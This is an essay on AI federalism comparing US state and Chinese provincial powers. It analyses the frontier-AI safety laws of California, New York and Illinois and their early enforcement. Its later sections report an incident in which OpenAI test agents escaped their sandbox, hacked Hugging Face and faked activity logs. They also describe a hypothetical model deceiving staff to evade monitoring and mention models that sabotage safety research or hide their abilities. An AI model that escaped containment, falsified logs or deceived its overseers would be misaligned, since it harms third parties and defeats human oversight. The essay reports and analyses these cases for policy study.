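# US state and Chinese provincial AI policy: does federalism slow AI development where a party-state cannot?

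## What powers over AI do a US state and a Chinese province have?

Each US state can pass its own laws on artificial intelligence (AI), which stand unless Congress overrides them or a court finds them unconstitutional. Chinese provinces and cities can also pass AI laws, but Beijing grants them that power and can undo their laws, and the Communist Party chooses local leaders.

In the US, California, New York and Illinois have put safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, and the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In China, Shanghai and Shenzhen have passed regulations mainly to promote the AI industry. This contrast may suggest that a federal system leaves room for some resistance to rapid AI development, while a party-state (in which one ruling party directs the government, the legislature and the courts at every level) does not.

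Here, *acceleration* means policy or competition that speeds up the development or adoption of more capable AI. A *brake* is a rule or act that delays, conditions or stops AI development or deployment. A *check* is the power of one body to restrain another that wants to go ahead.

A brake slows AI development, while a check is one body's power to restrain another. If Beijing decides that some kind of chatbot is dangerous and orders companies to hold it back, it applies a brake, possibly a very effective one. But nobody has restrained Beijing, which can let the companies resume whenever it changes its mind. If Washington wants a new model out quickly and a state requires a safety report first, the state has a check on Washington, and the reporting rule is the brake it applies. A state could also hold such a power for years without using it, in which case there is a check but no brake. A check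 is weak if the restrained body can remove it at will, so the rules on who can overrule whom matter as much as the rules on who may legislate.

### The American states

A US state can create crimes, reporting duties or new grounds for lawsuits concerning AI without a federal statute authorizing it to do so. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The broadest of these is the "police power", the general power to govern for the health, safety and welfare of residents. The federal government has no equivalent, so Congress must base each statute on a power that the Constitution grants it, such as the regulation of commerce among the states.

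It is less clear where the federal role should begin. As a rule of thumb, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, considers the states' case strongest on local matters of health and safety, and the federal case strongest on interstate commerce and national security. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) treats the development of the most capable models as largely an interstate matter and would ideally leave it mainly to the federal government. But he argues that nobody can draw the line in advance for a young technology. With electricity, for example, cities regulated first and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress claimed authority over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states.

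When state and federal law collide, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause settles the matter: valid federal law wins. Lawyers call the displacement of state law by federal law *preemption*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes the forms it takes:

- In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline, and the Supreme Court relied on it to block state guidelines on fare advertising.
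- In field preemption, Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer no room for the states, even for state rules that agree with the federal ones. Pennsylvania lost its own registration scheme for foreigners this way in 1941.
- In conflict preemption, a person cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. On this ground the Supreme Court in 2012 threw out Arizona's ban on unauthorized immigrants seeking work.

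In each case, judges ask what Congress intended. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers unless it made that intention clear, though the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

A state can delay a technology that federal regulators license if its reasons fall just outside the field that federal law occupies. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, but in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the storage and disposal of spent fuel. California won because its stated concerns were electricity supply and the economics of the plants, not radiation.

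A president cannot preempt a state law merely by opposing it. Preemption requires an act of Congress, or at least its authorization, according to *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the Trump administration's December 2025 order against state AI laws.

Courts can strike down a state law even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. This limit is called the *dormant Commerce Clause*. If a law treats in-state and out-of-state firms alike, courts strike it down only if the burden is "clearly excessive" relative to the local benefits. A federal district court used the doctrine in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* to strike down a New York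 law on adult material online. Internet publishers at the time could not tell who was in New York, so the state would in effect have set the rule for the whole country. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that large effects on a national market were not enough to strike down a California animal-welfare law.

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that AI companies are now in a much easier position than the publishers in *Pataki* were, because they can locate users and switch features on and off by state. That seems right for rules about what a product does for customers. It is less obviously right for rules about how a developer tests a model before release, because developers will usually build the same model for all states.

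The rule against *commandeering* also protects the states by barring Congress from ordering a state legislature to pass a law or state officials to run a federal program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* discusses a 1997 case in which the Court applied the rule to a federal law that made state officers carry out background checks on handgun buyers.

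Congress cannot command a state, but it can give private companies a right to be free of state rules. The Supreme Court reads the airline statute as giving airlines a federal right to set fares without state interference. The ban on commanding states would stop the federal government from making California's officials enforce a federal AI program, but it would not stop Congress from displacing California's own AI law.

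Congress faces similar limits when it attaches conditions to federal money. In *Protecting American Citizenship II*, Georgetown law professor Stephen Vladeck (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that a condition must appear clearly in the law, relate to the purpose of the money, stop short of coercion and violate no other part of the Constitution. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress had crossed the coercion limit with the Medicaid expansion in the Affordable Care Act.

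States also have a political source of independence: their voters elect governors and legislators, and no president can dismiss those officials. In testimony about immigration, Vladeck said that the remedy for people who dislike a state's policy is to vote in state elections. The same reasoning applies to AI policy.

### The Chinese provinces

China is a unitary state, so its provinces have only the powers that national law gives them. Each province has a legislature, called a people's congress, which meets in full only briefly. A smaller standing committee does much of the legislative work between sessions. Cities have the same two bodies. The national equivalents are the National People's Congress (NPC) and its Standing Committee. The full NPC has never voted down anything on its agenda, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the Chinese legislature.

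The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) divides up lawmaking power. Article 3 puts all legislation under the Party's leadership, and Article 4 makes economic development the central task of legislation. Under Article 80, a provincial people's congress or its standing committee may pass *local regulations* to suit local conditions, as long as they do not conflict with the Constitution, national laws or the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. Local regulations are laws and bind people in the province.

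Article 82 also lets a province legislate on a subject before the central government does, but any conflicting provision becomes void once a national law or State Council regulation takes effect. This resembles US preemption, except that the State Council can displace a provincial law by issuing a regulation, whereas a US president needs a statute.

Provinces cannot legislate on subjects that Article 11 reserves for national law, which include crimes and their punishment, the basic civil system, and the basic financial and foreign-trade systems. AI itself is not on the list, but a province could not make it a crime to release a dangerous model, whereas a US state could. A province probably could not create a general liability regime for AI harms either, since that would touch the basic civil system. Provinces can still use planning, technical standards and support for companies, which are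 useful for industrial policy.

Shanghai has the full powers of a province because it is a municipality directly under the central government, which Article 80 treats as equal to a province. The NPC Standing Committee has also authorized Shanghai's legislature to write special regulations for the Pudong New Area, a district of the city.

Most cities have much less power to legislate. Article 81 confines them to matters such as urban and rural development and management, ecological conservation, historic preservation and community-level governance, and the provincial standing committee must approve each regulation before it takes effect. In practice, these categories can be read broadly. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) notes that interpreters have taken "management" to include services for individuals and organizations as well as administrative regulation. China Daily's *More than 5,000 new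 regulations enacted at local level in 10 years* (2025) counts 323 prefecture-level cities with legislative power.

Shenzhen, the technology center in Guangdong province, has an additional power because it is a *special economic zone*, an area that Beijing set aside for economic experiment. Article 84, which does not include the provincial approval step, lets Shenzhen's legislature write regulations for the zone on the NPC's authority. These regulations may adapt national laws, and under Article 101 the adapted version prevails inside the zone. The Shenzhen People's Congress's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) apply to the zone. On paper, then, Shenzhen can depart from national law within its own borders, which no US state can do. However, Article 108 allows the authorizing body to annul a regulation that exceeds the authorization or does not serve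 its purpose, and to withdraw the authorization.

### How Beijing keeps control

Beijing controls the provinces above all through appointments. The Party's central leadership picks each province's Party secretary, who outranks the governor. It also picks the governor, although the provincial people's congress then holds the formal election. The same leadership decides where these officials go next: Li Qiang was Party secretary of Shanghai before he became premier, the head of the State Council, in 2023. A provincial leader who obstructed a policy that the central leadership wanted would be defying the people who control that leader's career. (The same dependence gives local officials a reason to compete at whatever Beijing rewards.)

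Beijing can also undo provincial laws one at a time, through a procedure called *recording and review*. A province must file each new regulation with the NPC Standing Committee and the State Council within 30 days of promulgating it. The Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, a professional staff of about 200, reviews the regulations. It can act on its own initiative, at the request of another state body or on a citizen's petition, and it can also review all the existing regulations on one subject.

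Changhao Wei, who runs NPC Observer, explains in Verfassungsblog's *Toward a More Rigorous Mechanism for Resolving Legislative Conflicts* (2024) that when a regulation fails review, the commission first contacts the local legislature informally, perhaps by telephone, and tries to persuade it to fix the problem. If that does not work, the commission sends a written opinion, and the legislature has two months to respond. If the legislature still refuses, the Standing Committee can annul the regulation. As of mid-2024 the Standing Committee had never done so, because informal contact had settled the vast majority of cases.

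The better-documented cases suggest that an unused power is not necessarily a weak one. *Reining in Rogue Legislation* (Wei 2021) describes a challenge to regulations in seven provinces that made private employers fire workers who had more children than the birth quota allowed. Guangdong fought hardest, warning that people who had lost their jobs would try to reopen their cases and disturb "social stability". The commission conceded that both sides had plausible legal arguments, but it directed all seven provinces to amend their regulations on the ground that the penalty no longer fitted the Party's population policy. A province can lose despite a decent legal case because consistency with the Party's major decisions is itself a ground of review.

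In November 2025, Shanghai's government repealed a rule that denied permanent local household registration (*hukou*) to applicants with a criminal record, after citizens complained and the commission found against the rule. Citizens and organizations submitted a record 6,705 requests for review that year, according to Changhao Wei's *2025 Recording & Review Report* (2026).

The official totals are large but harder to interpret. Yan (2026), in *On China's system of recording and review*, counts more than 26,000 documents that the issuing bodies have revised or repealed under the Standing Committee's supervision since the Party congress of 2012. Yan directs the office that does this work, and at least some of the total reflects routine updating rather than conflict. A single review after China adopted its Civil Code found 2,850 documents that needed amendment or repeal.

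The State Council can annul rules issued by a provincial government, but it must refer regulations passed by a provincial people's congress to the Legislative Affairs Commission (NPC Observer, *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking*, 2024). This protects provincial legislatures only modestly, because the State Council's own regulations outrank theirs.

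On paper, a province can also use the procedure in reverse, because Article 110 allows its standing committee to ask the NPC Standing Committee to review a State Council regulation. But NPC Observer noted in 2023 that none of the state bodies with this right had ever used it. A province cannot go to court either, because Chinese courts cannot strike down legislation. Since December 2023, a court with doubts about a regulation may refer them to the Supreme People's Court, which can then request a review, but that request also goes to the NPC Standing Committee.

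Provinces can still push back. Wei attributes the preference for quiet persuasion partly to the Standing Committee's need for other bodies' goodwill, and Guangdong evidently felt free to argue. But a province has no forum outside the Party's control where it could win the argument.

| | US state | Chinese province |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Nobody: the state's voters elect them | The Party's central leadership; the provincial people's congress formally elects the governor |
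| Who can annul its laws? | Courts can strike them down; Congress can displace them by statute | The NPC Standing Committee; a new national law or State Council regulation also voids conflicting provisions |
| By what procedure? | A lawsuit, in which judges apply the Constitution and federal statutes | Recording and review: informal contact, then a written opinion, then annulment (unused as of mid-2024) |
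| Can a court protect it from the center? | Yes, against commandeering and coercive funding conditions, but not against a valid federal law | No |

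## What do the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

All three laws require large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. Developers write their own plans, but a state can fine a large developer for breaking its plan. None of the laws lets a state block a release or stop a training run.

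California's law, SB 53, came first, and New York and Illinois later copied most of its text.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was California's second attempt to regulate frontier models. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It would also have required annual independent audits from 2026 and let the state Attorney General see the unredacted reports, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not their use was risky.

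Newsom then convened a group of experts, according to *From Veto to Victory* by the law firm BCLP. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was released in draft in March 2025 and finalized that June. It strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 a month later to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, SB 53 left out mandatory audits and the "kill switch," both controversial parts of the 2024 proposals. SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

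The expert report explains the general shift toward disclosure better than it explains the removal of the audits, because a version of SB 53 that Wiener wrote after the report still required annual audits, as LegiPlex recorded. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

### Which developers and which risks SB 53 covers

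SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. 10,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that number. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, provided that it uses, or intends to use, that much computing itself. A company that lightly adapts somebody else's model is therefore not covered.

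The heaviest duties apply to *large frontier developers*, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup could spend heavily on training and still have too little revenue to qualify.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's danger. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, those models will fall outside the law. The legislature acknowledged in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

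The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

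- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes many harms that people associate with AI. Job losses and a slow accumulation of small frauds are excluded because neither comes from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form.

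SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. California can therefore use SB 53 to regulate developers, but not to restrain a federal agency that lawfully uses a frontier model in a dangerous way.

### What California requires of developers

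**The safety framework.** A large frontier developer must write a *frontier AI framework* describing how it manages catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It must also cover risks from using models inside the company, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

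SB 53 lets developers choose their own safety standards. It sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't require models to pass any particular test. If a company promises in its framework to have outside experts confirm its safeguards against biological weapons before each release, it breaks the law if it skips that step. A competitor that made no such promise could lawfully release the same model without that outside review.

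A cautious company may therefore face more legal risk than a careless one, which gives companies some reason to promise less. They can also loosen their frameworks later. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public would at least learn that a company had weakened its commitments, and its stated reason.

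**The transparency report.** Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A developer can put all this in the system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model.

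Developers must publish the report "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, and no official has to read it before the model is released. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

**Risks from internal use.** The public report is due only when a company makes the model available to others, which could be months after its own staff start using it. In the meantime, the state relies on confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers must send to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule if it notifies the office in writing.

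**Incident reports.** A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
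- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53's list of reportable incidents is narrow. If hackers stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft, even though the thieves could later misuse the model. Only the deception category clearly covers warning signs that appear before anyone is harmed, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception "materially" increases catastrophic risk.

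Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must instead publish anonymized, aggregated findings each year, beginning January 1, 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, and may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists, and employees in other roles must rely on California's general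 whistleblower law.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised a concern every month, and report to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is among the stronger parts of the law because employees can sue without waiting for the Attorney General.

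**Penalties.** The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow its own framework. A false statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the law sets no civil fine for failing to do so. The main penalty provisions in New York and Illinois have the same gap.

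(SB 53 also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which is a measure to promote AI research.)

### What New York changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out much stricter. Under the bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, a large developer could not release a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by JD Supra. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PYMNTS. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

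Hochul signed that bill only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the operative text with a close copy of California's. The amendment removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

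The amendment widened New York's law in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to "more than 50", the same as California's. Some later summaries still give the old figures. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a 100-person threshold and a $100 million minimum for computing costs in New York, but neither appears in the amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

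New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has, while California allows 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, will administer the act. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each.

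New York's new office may write regulations, including new reporting or publication requirements, without new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53 and can only decide that a federal incident-reporting standard is strict enough for developers to follow instead of the state's. New York could therefore add requirements faster than California, although its office's power covers requirements to provide information and does not clearly extend to limiting what companies build.

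Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office naming their main owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the program's costs. The amended act has no whistleblower section. It applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, while California's definition of a frontier developer has no such geographic test.

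### What Illinois added

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It keeps California's definitions and whistleblower protections, and adopts New York's 72-hour deadline, disclosure filing and $3 million maximum penalty for repeat violations. Developers send reports to the state Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers do not need a published framework until 2028.

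Illinois also restored the independent audit, which supporters of the earlier laws had failed to secure, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

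The auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit covers compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. But an auditor could catch a company that promised a test and never ran it, which is hard for an outsider to discover from a published summary.

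In Illinois, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state agency and the Attorney General have a right only to the redacted copy. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have required an audit, but it would have given the state's Attorney General the full report on request.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
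|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports? | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
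| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure filing and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market and about 20% of the population, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026), which describes the result as a de facto national standard. That conclusion does not depend much on the market-share estimate, because a company that sells one model nationwide will probably write one framework and one incident procedure, and base them on the strictest deadline.

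### One developer under all three laws

An imaginary company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a new frontier model in 2028, when all three laws are fully in force.

The company does not ask any state for permission before it starts training. It already has a framework on its website, and it keeps current disclosure statements on file in New York and Illinois because it does business with frontier models in both states. After training, its engineers use the model internally for several months, and the company sends all three states summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from that use.

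On April 3, the developer releases the model and publishes a system card with the required risk summaries, which Illinois requires to be machine-readable. One document can satisfy all three laws, and the release does not depend on state officials' approval.

At 9 a.m. on May 1, the company's staff discover that the model has been deceiving them outside of testing to get around their monitoring. They conclude that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The company must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on May 4 and to California by May 16. If people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company would have to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

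The company does not have to withdraw the model unless its own framework requires it to. Later, the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the framework, and the public gets a redacted report.

Now suppose the company conceals the incident from all three states. If each state treats this as a single first violation, the maximum fines total $3 million, or 0.03% of the company's annual revenue. If the company had already violated the New York and Illinois laws, the total could be $7 million, or 0.07%. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, $3 million would be about 0.6% of revenue.

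A company could commit several violations at once, and the statutes do not specify whether an ongoing breach counts as one violation or many. But even at California's maximum fine, it would take 100 violations to cost the imaginary company 1% of its revenue. Under SB 1047, the largest fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, so the maximum would have risen with that cost.

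### Powers that none of the laws gives

The three statutes do not create a licensing system or require companies to get approval before releasing a model. They do not authorize any agency to halt training or order a company to withdraw a model, and they do not ban models above a certain level of risk.

The disclosure filing in New York and Illinois comes closest to a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. But the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and neither law lists a model's danger as grounds for refusing a complete filing. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

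SB 53 allows courts to issue injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. All three AI laws leave existing legal remedies in place, so an attorney general might seek a broader court order under another statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law. The outcome would depend on how a judge interpreted general business law, and a lawsuit would be a slow way to stop a training run.

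These laws therefore constrain development only lightly. Developers must publish some documents before releasing a model, which need not delay the release, and their own safety promises become legally binding. A company whose framework commits it to pause at some level of danger would break the law by continuing, although it could pay the fine or rewrite the framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

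California and Illinois bar their cities and counties from making separate rules on frontier-model safety. All three states would let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rule and the state has formally accepted it. Illinois would accept only a federal regime that also included independent audits.

Bailey's comparison, published on October 22, 2026, covers only California, New York and Illinois, which suggests that no fourth state had enacted a comparable law by then. California may soon go further. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reports that on September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed SB 1047. A governor's order cannot give agencies powers that the legislature has withheld, so a licensing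 system or a power to halt training would probably need a new statute.

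## Have the state laws changed what AI developers do?

California's SB 53 has somewhat changed what AI developers publish. There is little evidence that it has made their work safer, and no known case in which a state law delayed a release or a training run. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so the evidence comes from the first eleven months of California's law.

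These effects need separate evidence, since a developer could publish more without becoming more careful, or become more careful without slowing down.

### What developers disclose

Twelve AI companies had already published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, so SB 53 largely turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty.

SB 53's influence is clearest at Anthropic, which publishes a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their safety frameworks, found that Anthropic's promise in this document to list and justify any material update within 30 days uses nearly the same words as the law. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

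SB 53 sets no minimum quality for frameworks, and their quality was low shortly before it took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossibly strict criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

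Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. This wording would make it hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. SB 53 mostly asks companies to describe whatever approach they have chosen, so a low score does not show that a company is violating the law.

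Companies also tend to loosen their frameworks without clearly announcing it. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, companies did not say what had changed and in which direction for 64% of the material changes. That figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. By the stricter standard, companies did not disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

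These figures do not measure the effect of SB 53, because the sample includes revisions from before the law took effect. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. But the study points to a gap in the law. A company must justify a material change to its framework but does not have to list each commitment it altered.

Disclosure to the state is even harder to assess. The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported to California, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until January 2027.

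The best-known incident did not produce a mandatory report. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned of the agents' role from OpenAI.

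KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the state's position to the lack of injuries or catastrophic harm, and to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may be narrower than that, because SB 53 excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. California could perhaps have treated this as reportable deception if it also showed that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The emergency office instead told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

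New York and Illinois closely followed California's definitions, so their shorter deadlines would probably not have helped.

The missing report matters because SB 53 is supposed to inform later policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Under SB 53, companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. This works only if the state learns about incidents that should change its policy, so *Trust but Verify* urges California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious ones.

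Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the legislators responsible for AI and chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### The first dispute under SB 53

The first public accusation of a violation came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. CEO Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

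The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required OpenAI to apply its framework's special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have done so before the release. If the group is right, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 makes illegal.

OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied. As Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported, the company's defense had two parts:

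- The framework required the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said that it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model.
- GPT-5.3-Codex did not show long-range autonomy. OpenAI based this on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

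Critics rejected both parts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No fine or court ruling appears to have followed, so whether OpenAI broke the law remains unsettled.

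OpenAI's argument about wording may be correct, but a company that explains an ambiguous promise only when it releases the model has, in effect, chosen the meaning after seeing the test results. If California routinely accepts this, any framework that leaves room for interpretation will be hard to enforce.

The dispute does offer some support for the view of AEI's John Bailey that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The Midas Project could make its case only by comparing a published framework with a published safety report, and OpenAI had to answer in public. But OpenAI had published such documents voluntarily before SB 53. The law added the threat of a penalty, which California has not visibly used.

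### Have developers become safer?

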